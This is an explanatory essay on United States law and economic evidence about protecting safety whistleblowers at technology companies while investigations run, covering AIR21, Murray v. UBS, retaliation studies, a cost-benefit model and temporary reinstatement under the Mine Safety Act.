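# Legal protection for safety whistleblowers in technology companies while an investigation runs

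## Who is protected, from what, and during which investigation

A safety whistleblower is a worker who reports a danger to the public from the employer's products or activities to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or, in some cases, a journalist. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers for such reports. An employer may still do so, and a worker who loses a job must then file a complaint that an agency or a court can take years to decide. Legislatures have disagreed about what should happen to the worker's job and pay before anyone has established whether the danger was real or why the employer acted.

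The word "whistleblower" has no single legal meaning. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) that each federal agency defines it to suit its own work. *Selected Anti-Retaliation Provisions for Reporting Wrongdoing in State Whistleblower Statutes* (Hawkins, 2026) relies on the definition in *Black's Law Dictionary*, which covers only employees who report wrongdoing to a governmental or law-enforcement agency. That definition would exclude an engineer who tells only a manager, although several important statutes cover such a report. A report inside the company is an internal disclosure, a report to an authority is an external disclosure, and a report to the press or the public is a public disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids the employer to punish. Retaliation is any such punishment, including dismissal,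 demotion, suspension and threats.

### Employment at will

Private employment in the United States is "at will" by default. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason except an illegal one or for no reason, and the worker is equally free to leave. This is the presumption in every state except Montana, where a 1987 statute requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. Most other countries also require cause. Muhl (2001), in *The employment-at-will doctrine*, traces the American rule to the second half of the nineteenth century and the idea that employers should be as free to dismiss workers as workers were to quit.

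*Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974) shows what the rule meant for someone who warned of a dangerous product. George Geary had sold steel tubing for the company for fourteen years. He believed that it had not adequately tested a new high-pressure casing, which he thought endangered anyone who used it. By his account, his superiors told him to follow directions. He agreed but kept objecting, and took the matter to a vice-president. The company re-evaluated the casing and withdrew it, then fired him. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania took all of this as true and still held that he had no claim. The majority thought the natural inference was that Geary "had made a nuisance of himself", and it worried that such suits would inhibit employers' judgments about their staff. It conceded that the power of dismissal is especially open to abuse when an employee must exercise expert judgment on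 product safety, but Geary was a salesman. Justice Roberts, dissenting, pointed out that Geary had been right and that the company might well have fired him for keeping quiet.

Judges elsewhere had already begun to make an exception for dismissals that offend public policy. California's courts were first, in 1959, in the case of an agent whom the Teamsters union fired the day after he testified truthfully to a legislative committee, against the union's instructions. Muhl counted 43 states, including Pennsylvania, with some form of the exception by October 2000. Its scope varies by state. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court applied it to a man who had told the police about a co-worker's possible crimes, though no statute required or permitted him to. Two years later Wisconsin's supreme court limited it to policies already written into law, and added that praiseworthy conduct was not enough.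 New York's highest court refused to create the exception and left the question to the legislature.

NCSL reports that most states accept only public policy found in their constitutions and statutes. In those states, an engineer who reports a danger that no rule yet forbids gets little protection from the judge-made public-policy exception, and has to rely on a statute written to protect such reports.

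### A statute for each industry

Congress has passed whistleblower laws one sector at a time, and no general federal law covers private employees. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that handles many retaliation complaints, was enforcing 25 whistleblower laws in July 2026. State laws add further protections. An older NCSL count found about seventeen states with a statute covering private employees who report wrongdoing in general, and Hawkins sets out the state provisions now in force in 51 tables, one for each state and the District of Columbia.

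The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* notes that no federal whistleblower statute specifically covers technology workers. Where the facts fit, they can use laws written for other purposes, mainly the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which concerns workplace hazards, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which concerns fraud at listed companies. So a worker who warns of a software fault may have strong protection at an aircraft manufacturer but little for warning of the same kind of fault at a company that sells the software to the public.

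### One engineer, four inquiries

In a hypothetical case, an engineer reports on day 0 that someone altered the results of a product's safety test. The company suspends the engineer on day 10 and dismisses the engineer on day 30 for "mishandling information". It closes its inquiry into the test on day 120. On day 400, an agency rules on the engineer's complaint that the company retaliated against the engineer for reporting. By then the engineer has been out of the job for 370 days. The case leaves open whether the engineer was right, whether the alteration broke any regulation, and whether a regulator also received the report, because these facts matter under only some laws.

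People speak of "the investigation" in a dispute like this as if there were one. There can be four.

| Inquiry | Who conducts it | What it has to settle | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the safety concern | The company | Did someone alter the test, and is the product dangerous? | Ends on day 120 |
| Into the employee | The company | Did the engineer break a company rule? | Ends by day 30 |
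| Into the product | A safety regulator | Does the product or the test break safety law? | May never begin |
| Into the retaliation complaint | An agency or a court | Did the report help bring about the suspension or dismissal? | Ends on day 400 |

Whether the engineer was right about the test does not determine whether the dismissal was lawful. The company could have retaliated on day 30 even if it finds on day 120 that the test was sound, and it could have had a lawful reason for the dismissal even if the engineer was right.

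The separation is clearest in American aviation. Under the whistleblower provision of AIR21, a 2000 statute, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigates only the alleged safety violation, while OSHA investigates and rules on the retaliation. In *How to File an AIR21 Whistleblower Complaint*, the FAA promises to keep the reporter's identity from the company. OSHA, according to GAO, offers confidentiality only to certain witnesses other than the complainant. A worker can therefore remain unidentified to the company during the safety investigation, but has to be identified to complain of losing the job.

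GAO reports that the Federal Trade Commission takes tips about fraud and anticompetitive conduct but has no statutory authority to protect the people who send them. The Securities and Exchange Commission investigates retaliation but did not report providing relief for it, whereas OSHA does provide relief.

American law protects employees least when the company investigates them. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds writes that, apart from the statute covering the military, whistleblower laws generally do not protect against retaliatory investigations. Federal civil servants can challenge one only if it ends in a prohibited act such as dismissal. Between day 10 and day 30, the engineer may therefore have no legal way to stop the company from searching for a reason to dismiss them. The suspension may not be covered either, since some laws cover only suspensions of a certain length.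 The FAA's *What is the AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program?* warns workers that their protection "occurs only after the fact of discrimination", and that filing a complaint gives them no special status that the company must honour.

Deadlines make this worse, because an engineer who waits to be vindicated before filing a retaliation complaint will probably file too late. The filing period generally starts when the worker is punished or learns of the punishment, regardless of where the company's own inquiry stands. It ranges from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years for federal employees, with 90 days under AIR21. The 30-day limit expires on day 60 if counted from the dismissal, and the 90-day limit expires on day 120, the day the company announces what it found about the test. Both expire twenty days earlier if counted from the suspension.

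### What makes a disclosure protected

Three things decide whether a report qualifies: its content, its recipient and the reporter's state of mind.

Most statutes protect a report only if it concerns a breach of law, often of a particular body of law. According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid* to AIR21, revised in April 2026, an aviation worker need not name the rule but must describe a practice or event specifically enough for someone to investigate it. The aid lists falsified records as a typical concern, so an altered safety test could well qualify if aviation law governed the test. Some statutes also protect reports of danger, whether or not a law was broken. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give the example of railroad workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions". They argue that the difference matters most for new technology, which the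 law is slow to cover. A pending federal bill would extend this protection to AI employees.

A report can lose protection if it goes to the wrong recipient. AIR21 covers information given to the employer or the federal government, but not to a newspaper. Other laws cover reports to Congress or an inspector general, and a few protect public disclosure, sometimes depending on whether the information is secret.

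Most of these laws require the worker to have a reasonable belief. According to OSHA's guide, the worker must sincerely think that someone has broken the law, is breaking it or probably will, and a reasonable person with the same training and experience must be able to think so too. A worker who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected. This rule makes it possible to protect workers before the facts are known, because an agency can judge what the engineer knew on day 0 without waiting for day 120. The engineer's expertise lends weight to the suspicion, but a test specialist who overlooked an innocent explanation that any specialist would have seen may not meet the standard, even where a salesman like Geary would.

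### Contributing factor, and the employer's defence

Dismissing a worker after a protected disclosure is retaliation only if the employer knew or suspected that the worker made the report, and the report played a part in the decision. Under AIR21, Sarbanes-Oxley and some other statutes, the worker need only show that the report was a "contributing factor", one cause among possibly several. Direct proof is rare, so investigators look at whether managers were hostile to the report, how the company treated comparable employees, whether its stated reason is credible, and how soon the punishment followed. A suspension ten days after the report would help the engineer's case.

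The leading case concerns Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, who told a supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him in early 2012, about a month after his second complaint. A jury found for him, and UBS argued on appeal that he should have had to prove a retaliatory motive. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), holding that an employer that treats a worker worse because of a protected report is liable even if it bore the worker no ill will.

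The law is less settled on how much of a contribution the worker must show. Under OSHA's guide, a factor counts if it "in any way affects" the outcome. When Murray's case returned to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, the court set aside his $903,300 award, with one judge dissenting (*Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC*, 2025). The trial judge had told the jury to ask whether Murray's report "tended to affect" his dismissal "in any way", but the majority held that the report must actually have helped cause it. For example, if a company merely consults a lawyer about the risk of a suit before dismissing a whistleblower, the report has affected the dismissal without contributing to it. Decisions from ten other federal appeals courts use the broader wording, though the Second Circuit observed that none had approved it as a jury instruction. In November 2025, almost fourteen years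 after Murray lost his job, the Supreme Court declined to take up the question, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025).

The difference could matter to the engineer if the report led the company to examine the engineer's file access and the search found a real breach of the rules. Under OSHA's wording, the report plainly affected the outcome. The company could argue before the Second Circuit that the breach alone caused the dismissal, and the engineer would answer that it would not have checked the file access without the report.

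If the worker proves contribution, the employer can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This is a heavier burden than the worker's, which is only to make the claim more likely than not. The Supreme Court framed the comparison as one with an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. A rule against mishandling information would therefore not be enough for the engineer's company. It would need strong evidence, such as its treatment of other staff who did the same, that it would have dismissed an engineer who had made no report for the same act. The comparison becomes difficult if the engineer copied the test files to make the report, because the alleged misconduct is then also the means of disclosure, and the files may contain trade secrets that the company is entitled to guard.

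## The argument for protecting employees before the facts are known, and the objections

Under the rules described so far, the engineer in the hypothetical case gets an answer on day 400. Interim protection is any order or rule that preserves a worker's job, pay or status before that answer arrives. The argument for it is that employees often learn of a danger before anyone outside the company does, and have to decide whether to speak before anyone has established who is right. A remedy that may come years later does little to change that decision. Dismissal also removes a witness from the inquiry and discourages colleagues from speaking. Legislators who want to hear about dangers early therefore have to protect some people whose warnings will turn out to be wrong.

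Economists have tested several of these steps, though mostly on fraud and workplace injuries rather than dangerous products.

### What employees know, and what happens to them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. In 152 of them, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed only 17 percent of those 152, but that was more than any other single group, compared with about 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dyck and colleagues' explanation is that employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while a regulator has to look for it. The employees' share might be higher for altered safety tests, which need not leave any trace in published accounts.

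In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the company fired that person, pushed them into quitting or greatly changed their responsibilities. That is about 14 of 17 cases, more than one of which involved the same executive, Donald McLendon. In ten other cases the employee stayed anonymous. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities whose co-workers shunned him, said he would not blow the whistle again.

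A larger study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), found milder consequences. It followed up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, which pays whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from companies that defrauded it. In more than a third of cases the employee reported being fired, and in 21 percent the company did not retaliate. One, five and ten years after the suit, the whistleblowers' incomes, which the researchers inferred from the neighbourhoods they lived in, were 7 to 9 percent lower than those of people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same companies. Among 89 whistleblowers whose careers the researchers could trace, finding another job took about a year on average, and about half moved to one at least as good.

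Interim pay would cover that first year. These whistleblowers could also expect a reward of about $140,000 on average. The Act offers such rewards for exposing fraud on the government, but not for warning the public about a dangerous product.

Retaliation is less common in the workforce at large. The CFA Institute cites a 2011 survey in which 22 percent of American workers who had reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation. That survey covered misconduct of every severity, while Dyck and colleagues studied accusations that could ruin a company. This difference probably explains much of the gap. Among workers who saw wrongdoing and did not report it, 46 percent gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

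### Whether a softer landing brings more warnings

All of these figures except the last describe people who spoke up. To study people who stayed silent, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) looked at large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After an increase, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in firms with weak employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. A seminar abstract of the same research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that eliminated job losses for whistleblowers would raise complaints by 36.9 percent. This estimate is extrapolated from changes in benefits. An interim order would do less, since it can lapse when the agency rules.

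Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied a cut in financial protection for workers who lose their jobs. In 2013 North Carolina reduced its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and paid benefits for fewer weeks. The share of sexual harassment charges that the federal agency judged to have merit, or that ended in a settlement, then rose by 7 percentage points, an increase of more than 30 percent relative to other states. Dahl and Knepper argue that dismissal had become more frightening, so victims came forward only with the most severe or clear-cut cases.

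Both studies support the claim that income in the months after a dismissal affects workers' decisions to speak up. Like interim pay, unemployment benefit reaches the worker without a ruling on whether the employer retaliated. Damages can take far longer. The railroad company CSX fired two employees after they raised safety concerns in 2017. In October 2024, OSHA announced that a federal judge had ordered CSX to reinstate them and pay $453,000.

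Late remedies are not useless, however. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, used the fact that state courts adopted the public-policy exception to at-will employment at different times. Fifteen states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Johnson and colleagues found that adoption cut rates of workplace injury and illness by 11 to 13 percent, beginning the following year. The exception gave workers no pay while they waited. It let them sue afterwards, and it exposed employers to punitive damages, which can be very large. Statutes against retaliation had a weaker and less consistent effect, except where they carried heavy penalties. (The court-made rule also protected workers who claimed compensation for an injury, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from whistleblowing.)

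A large enough remedy can deter a company even if it arrives years later. This weakens the argument that only early protection works but doesn't defeat it, because workers still have to pay rent while they wait for a possible judgment that the company has years to plan around.

Evidence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 is also discouraging. Dyck and colleagues found that, among externally exposed frauds, the share that employees exposed fell from 18 percent before the law to 13 percent after it. The result is fragile, because only five of the later cases involved employees, and their share rose when cases were weighted by the money paid in settlements and fines. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is a small reward for someone who is shunned by colleagues and never promoted, and that it is worth nothing if the company goes bankrupt. These explanations apply equally to interim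 protection.

None of these studies measured interim protection itself. What they support is a narrower claim, that workers report more when dismissal costs them less.

### What protection would have to achieve

A simple model shows how much good interim protection would have to do. It is worth its cost when

p × d × H > C + r × L

where

- p is the chance that the concern is sound;
- d is the chance that protection makes the difference between averting the harm and not averting it;
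- H is the harm averted, in dollars;
- C is the cost of the worker's pay;
- r is the added chance that the worker's continued access leads to a loss, for example through a leak or sabotage;
- L is the size of that loss.

Suppose C is $250,000, roughly a year's pay and benefits for a well-paid engineer, and H is $1 billion. If continued access adds no risk, protection is justified when p × d exceeds 1 in 4,000. A concern with a 1 in 100 chance of being sound would meet that threshold if protection had a better than 1 in 40 chance of making the difference.

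If the worker's access adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $1 million, which brings the total cost to $1.25 million and raises the threshold to 1 in 800. Paid leave without access, in which the worker keeps pay and benefits but cannot enter premises, systems or files, removes that expected loss and returns the threshold to 1 in 4,000.

The result depends heavily on the size of the danger:

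| Harm averted | p × d must exceed, on paid leave without access | p × d must exceed, with continued access |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 800 |
| $100 million | 1 in 400 | 1 in 80 |
| $10 million | 1 in 40 | 1 in 8 |
| $1 million | 1 in 4 | Never worth it |

The argument for protecting employees who have little evidence therefore applies to large dangers to the public, not to every grievance at work.

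Only one of the six inputs, C, comes from payroll records, and the other five are guesses. H, the size of the possible disaster, is the least reliable because the person asking for protection will often supply it. Someone who alleges a disaster ten times as large needs only a tenth of the probability to qualify, so an agency that used this formula to decide individual claims would encourage exaggeration. That is a good reason for legislators to use the formula, if at all, only when they design a scheme, and to have agencies decide claims by the reasonable-belief test.

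The unemployment-benefit study provides a starting point for estimating d. If full protection raised complaints by 36.9 percent, about 27 percent of all complaints would be made only because of it. If a company or regulator then acted in time on one sound complaint in ten, d would be about 2.7 percent. For a $1 billion harm, p would have to exceed roughly 1 in 110 on paid leave, or 1 in 22 with access. Those thresholds are still low, though much higher than 1 in 4,000. The estimate could be too high or too low, because it ignores the value of keeping a witness and uses a figure from ordinary workplace hazards.

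Paid leave isn't always the better choice, either. It removes the security risk but may also reduce d, because an engineer who cannot see the test files is less useful to the inquiry. With the same $1 billion figures and a 1 in 10 chance that the concern is sound, access is worth its risk if it raises d by more than one percentage point. A company could limit the reduction in d by preserving the files and letting the engineer go through them with an investigator.

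The employer pays C and bears most of the security risk, while much of H would fall on the public. A company that counts only its own costs may therefore dismiss a worker whom the public would want it to keep.

### Workers who expect to be dismissed anyway

A worker about to lose a job for poor performance has a reason to find something to report. Interim protection strengthens that reason because the pay begins before anyone has tested the claim.

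Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, studied this incentive in a laboratory experiment with 600 subjects, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, subjects played in groups of four. An employer could break a rule for profit, an employee could report it, a prosecutor could pay to investigate, and a third party bore the harm. Half the employees, chosen at random, were so unproductive that the employer would gain by replacing them. The employer could dismiss any employee in some sessions, but in others could not dismiss one who had filed a report, whether true or false.

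| Behaviour | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees report real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees report real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees report misconduct that did not happen | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees report misconduct that did not happen | 14% | 38% |
| Prosecutors investigate after a report | 93% | 65% |

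Protection led to more true reports, but also to so many false ones that prosecutors investigated less often, and employers broke the rule no less often than before. The problem grew with experience. In the last ten rounds, less productive employees made a false report 90 percent of the time when they had the chance, and prosecutors followed up only 57 percent of reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues also tried protecting employees only if an investigation confirmed the report. False claims became much rarer, employers broke the rule less often, and employees were still more willing to report real misconduct than they were with no protection.

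This is serious evidence, and the field studies don't rebut it, because only the experiment examined protection that a worker gains simply by reporting. A worker cannot obtain unemployment benefit by inventing a safety concern, and receives a reward under the False Claims Act only if the claim succeeds.

Its design also left out most of the safeguards in real statutes. The employee knew for certain whether the employer had broken the rule, so every false report was a lie, and lying carried no penalty. The prosecutor had no way to tell a plausible report from an implausible one. A protected employee could not be dismissed for any reason. AIR21, by contrast, has the reasonable-belief test and lets the employer show that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. California's law for AI developers also makes an exception for unrelated misconduct.

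These safeguards mostly operate at the end of the case, but interim pay starts at the beginning, so a scheme needs some early check on the claim. Some regimes give employers a right to be heard before reinstatement. The most useful evidence at that stage is the order of events. If the company had begun a documented process to dismiss the engineer a month before day 0, it could produce the papers within days. If all the complaints about the engineer's work date from after the report, that would lend some support to the claim of retaliation.

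### A flood of weak reports

Even honest workers may send in weaker reports once speaking becomes safer. Dahl and Knepper's result implies as much: if fear holds back the less clear-cut cases, then reducing fear will release them. Mechtenberg and colleagues also point out that OSHA dismissed 56 percent of the retaliation complaints it decided between 2006 and 2016. (Those decisions were about retaliation, not about whether the safety concerns were sound.)

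Complaints can be weaker on average and still reveal more real dangers. After unemployment benefits rose, inspectors received more complaints and also found more violations. Dey and colleagues got a similar result when court decisions made False Claims Act suits more lucrative. The number of suits rose by 6.9 percent in the affected districts, the Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit, and a larger share ended in settlement. Employees were no less likely to raise the matter inside the company first. These findings are only partly reassuring about interim protection, because a reward that depends on success discourages weak claims, while guaranteed pay does not. The same problem affects a study described by Chicago Booth, in which exposure to whistleblower laws that also offered rewards reduced the probability of accounting fraud by about 7 percent.

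The effect of weak reports depends mostly on whether investigators can handle the volume. An agency with enough staff to sort reports quickly can deal with a hundred weak ones in some hours of work. In an understaffed agency, they delay work on a strong report, and officials may learn to ignore all reports, as the prosecutors in the experiment began to do. If legislators add protection without adding investigators, the number of reports could rise without any improvement in safety.

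### Security risks and people wrongly accused

An employer may have good reason to fear a worker who is angry, expects to lose the job and can still open the company's most sensitive files. Suspending the worker's access and placing them on paid leave addresses most of that fear. The worker would still have whatever they already know or have copied, but this is also true after dismissal, and a former employee who is no longer paid may have less reason to be careful.

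Colleagues may see a worker's leave as a sign of guilt, and a company could use leave to get a critic out of the building. Whether leave protects or punishes the worker depends on details such as whether they keep full pay and can still give evidence, and on whether the company has to show a real security concern before imposing it.

The formula has no term for harm to people whom a report wrongly accuses. An innocent manager whom the engineer suspects of altering the test may spend months under suspicion, and the company may lose customers. If a false alarm costs $1 million in total, and protection caused the report, adding that cost would raise the threshold for a $1 billion danger from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 800, the same increase that the security risk produced. Publicity can make the cost far larger. In the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, share prices fell by 20 percent on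 average in the two days around the revelation. Those cases had passed a screen for frivolous suits, but a convincing false accusation might do similar damage until someone disproved it.

The reply is that the company can keep paying the engineer without judging the manager, while it investigates the test in confidence and hears the manager's account. This reply is much stronger when the report goes to a manager or regulator than when it goes to a newspaper, which is a reason to attach stricter conditions to public disclosure. The manager also needs a remedy against an accuser who lied, but extending it to every accuser who was mistaken would bring back the fear that the law set out to reduce.

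### Protecting the job without fixing the danger

A company can obey an order to keep paying the engineer without ever looking at the test. According to the employees' court papers in the False Claims Act cases, companies mostly ignored the issue, opening an internal investigation in only 6 percent of cases and trying to cover the issue up in 10 percent. People who got a satisfactory answer inside the company had less reason to sue, so the true rate of investigation is surely higher, but these cases show that a report can easily lead nowhere.

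Job protection did reduce workplace injuries. Johnson and colleagues found that employers complied better with safety rules after courts adopted the public-policy exception. Injuries fell much more among unionized employers, which the researchers attribute partly to unions' help in filing claims. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, by Bozos and co-authors, finds that after some states passed laws against lawsuits meant to silence critics, injury rates fell at establishments in those states relative to establishments of the same firms elsewhere.

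In both cases, employees already had somewhere to take a complaint. Workplace safety has inspectors, written standards and a system of injury compensation, all of which can make a hazard expensive for the employer. For a new kind of product, there may be no regulator with authority to examine it, in which case protection would keep the engineer paid but would not get the test inspected. Protection would still have some value, because the engineer would remain available if someone decided to inspect it later. But the d in the formula would be small, and legislators could probably raise it more by requiring an independent inquiry than by improving the terms of the engineer's leave.

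### If the concern proves unfounded

If a competent inquiry finds on day 120 that nobody altered the test, the employer will ask why it should keep paying. The laboratory results seem to favour the employer, since protection worked best in those experiments when it depended on proof.

But the employees in the laboratory knew the truth before they reported, which employees in real companies seldom do. An engineer who thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a product could cause a billion-dollar disaster ought to say so. Under a rule that protected only proven reports, that engineer would have a 9 in 10 chance of being unprotected. The rule would silence people when the expected harm is large but the evidence is still incomplete. Making workers repay their interim wages after an honest mistake would have much the same effect.

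If the company's own finding that a concern was unfounded could end the protection, the company would have a reason to finish its investigation quickly and find nothing. Only an independent finding should end it, and even that would leave the retaliation complaint open.

An independent finding should still remove the safety reason for keeping the engineer close to the inquiry, and it may justify moving the engineer to other work on the same pay while the retaliation complaint continues. An engineer who repeats the allegation without new evidence, after seeing a sound explanation, may no longer have a reasonable belief, and the law need not protect the repetition. If the inquiry shows that the engineer invented the alteration, protection should end at once and the engineer should repay the wages, because the report never qualified for protection.

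## United States mines: back to work while the complaint is investigated

Miners have the strongest interim protection in American whistleblower law. Under Section 105(c) of the 1977 Federal Mine Safety and Health Act, miners who lose their jobs after raising a safety problem can return to work, or at least to the payroll, before the government decides whether the company retaliated. This is called temporary reinstatement, and it requires only that the miner's complaint was "not frivolously brought". Aviation and trucking law offer preliminary reinstatement, which comes only after an agency has made a first finding for the worker.

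Congress passed the Act after a series of mining disasters. The Senate committee responsible for it wanted miners to take an active part in enforcement, and noted that many worked in remote places where the mine offered the only real employment. In a report quoted at length in the Seventh Circuit's *Vulcan Construction Materials, L.P. v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* (2012), the committee called temporary reinstatement "an essential protection" for miners who could not afford even a short time without pay.

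The Act protects a miner who complains to the company itself of "an alleged danger or safety or health violation", according to the U.S. Code's *Procedure for enforcement*. It therefore covers internal disclosures, including warnings about dangers that break no rule.

### From complaint to order

The miner complains to the Labor Department, whose Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects mines. The department sends the company a copy and starts to investigate. If it finds the complaint was not frivolously brought, it applies to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), a tribunal outside the department, for an order reinstating the miner. The commission must order immediate reinstatement if the complaint meets that standard. Only the department can make this application, so a miner it turns away gets no interim order.

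The company can ask for a hearing before one of the commission's judges. FMSHRC's *Procedural Rules* (2026) limit the hearing to whether the complaint is frivolous. The department has the burden of proof but may call the miner as its only witness. The company may cross-examine the miner and present its own witnesses and documents. If the company does not want a hearing, the judge decides from the written filings. The company can appeal to the commissioners, but it must obey the order in the meantime unless they suspend it, which they do only in extraordinary circumstances.

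The table shows how these rules would apply to the engineer from the hypothetical case if the Act covered the engineer's company. In it, the engineer complains on day 35, five days after the dismissal.

| Step | Time limit | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Worker complains to the Labor Department | 60 days after the punishment | Day 35 |
| Department starts its investigation | 15 days after the complaint | Day 50 at the latest |
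| Department finds the complaint not frivolous and applies for an order | No separate limit | Day 81 |
| Company asks for a hearing | 10 days after receiving the application | Day 91 |
| Judge holds the hearing | 10 days after the request | Day 101 |
| Judge rules | 7 days after the hearing | Day 108 |
| Department decides whether the company retaliated | 90 days after the complaint | Day 125 |

The engineer is out of the job for 78 days instead of 370. Much of that time passes between the complaint and the department's application, the one step without its own deadline. The table allows 46 days for this step, the time the department took in 2013 for a miner named Piper, whose case FMSHRC later reviewed. If the department applied on day 50 and the company did not ask for a hearing, the order could come around day 60.

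The later steps can run close to schedule, but even the strongest interim protection can leave a worker without wages for months. North Fork Coal fired Mark Gray, who installed roof bolts in one of its mines, on May 15, 2009. According to FMSHRC, the department applied for his reinstatement on August 13, and a judge heard the case on September 2. The judge issued an order on September 8, 26 days after the application and 116 days after Gray lost his job.

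### What "not frivolously brought" means

The leading interpretation is the Eleventh Circuit's *Jim Walter Resources, Inc. v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* (1990). Michael Price and Joe John Vacha were safety committeemen, elected by their fellow miners to inspect the mine and report hazards, and both had made many complaints. In 1987 their employer introduced random drug tests, and the safety committeemen were the only hourly workers who had to take them.

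Price had warned managers that he had trouble urinating in front of other people. Managers joked about it, and one put a styrofoam cup labelled as Price's "practice cup" in front of the two men. On the day of the test, both men tried for about four hours to produce a sample while a supervisor watched. The company refused to let them come back the next morning and suspended them, intending to dismiss them for insubordination. Both took drug tests elsewhere the next day, and the results were negative.

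An arbitrator upheld the dismissals that April. In July a commission judge ordered the company to take the men back, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed. The court conceded that the men had "only scant proof" linking any particular safety report directly to their dismissal. But managers had been openly hostile, and the company had allowed miners at other sites several hours or a night to produce a sample. This evidence was enough to show that the complaints were not frivolous. The arbitrator's ruling carried no weight because he had mainly decided whether the men broke a work rule.

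The company also argued that such a lax standard deprived it of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The court replied that, according to the Senate report, a complaint passes only if it "appears to have merit". It saw almost no difference between this and "reasonable cause to believe", the standard in a trucking law whose basic procedure the Supreme Court had accepted in 1987. Unlike trucking companies, mine operators also got a full hearing, with a neutral judge, before reinstatement. The court added that even if the standard was lower, Congress had meant employers to bear more of the risk of a mistaken order, since they lose little by employing a miner a while longer.

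The court may have overstated the similarity between the two standards. The Seventh Circuit quotes two commissioners who described the miners' standard as deliberately "set low" so that a miner could return to work while the department investigated more thoroughly. It is certainly lower than the usual test for a court order before trial, which requires a probability of winning. Some applications still fail. In 2000 the commission, with two members dissenting, upheld the refusal of one because the evidence suggested that the employer honestly believed the miner had resigned, according to Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 2000-99-D*.

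The engineer would very likely pass. The suspension came ten days after the report, and in 1999 a judge relied on close timing when he ordered a miner's reinstatement, according to Ezel's *FMSHRC ALJ decision Docket WEVA 99-85-D, WEVA 99-84-D*. The company could produce its rule against mishandling information and evidence that the engineer broke it, but that might not be enough, since Jim Walter Resources lost even with an arbitrator's ruling in its favour. The company would have a stronger case if it could prove that it had begun the dismissal before day 0.

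The judge would not have to decide whether anyone altered the test, so the hearing could go ahead with little technical evidence. That would help considerably when a product's details are secret or dangerous.

### When the government drops the case

Under the statute, temporary reinstatement lasts "pending final order on the complaint". If the department investigated and found no retaliation, the commission's rules required the judge to end the reinstatement, although the miner could still pursue the case alone. For decades nobody seriously disputed this. In 2006, after the department objected, the commission deleted the requirement and left the question to litigation.

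Gray's case raised the question of whether reinstatement continues after the department declines to pursue a miner's complaint. The department told Gray on November 20, 2009, that it would not pursue his complaint, and he brought his own action. A judge ended his reinstatement, but in 2011 the commission voted three to two that it should have continued. The Sixth Circuit reversed the commission's decision in *North Fork Coal Corp. v. Federal Mine Safety & Health Review Commission* (2012). Two months later, the Seventh Circuit reached the same result in the case of Peter Dunne, whom Vulcan had dismissed.

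Both courts relied on the wording and layout of the Act. It uses "complaint" for what the miner files with the department and for what the department files with the commission, but calls the miner's own case an "action". It provides for reinstatement only in the subsection about the department's role. The Sixth Circuit thought the text ambiguous and found support in 27 years of practice, while the Seventh thought it clear. The Seventh Circuit also explained that the standard changes because Congress gives the miner the benefit of the doubt early on, but the department's findings take precedence once it has investigated.

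The department had a serious counterargument. It said that only the commission issues "orders", so the department's decision not to sue cannot be the "final order" that ends reinstatement. It added that retaliation may well have occurred even where it declines to proceed, because investigators have 90 days and may miss evidence that a hearing would bring out.

Judge Sutton, concurring in Gray's case, was more concerned about incentives. He worried that any miner would file an action if that were enough to keep the pay coming. The case was still going thirty-five months after Gray's reinstatement, and the Act gave the company no way to recover the wages if Gray lost. Sutton suggested that a miner in this position might still seek reinstatement on the grounds courts normally require, such as a likelihood of success and irreparable harm. That seems a sensible compromise, since only miners with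 strong evidence could stay on the payroll.

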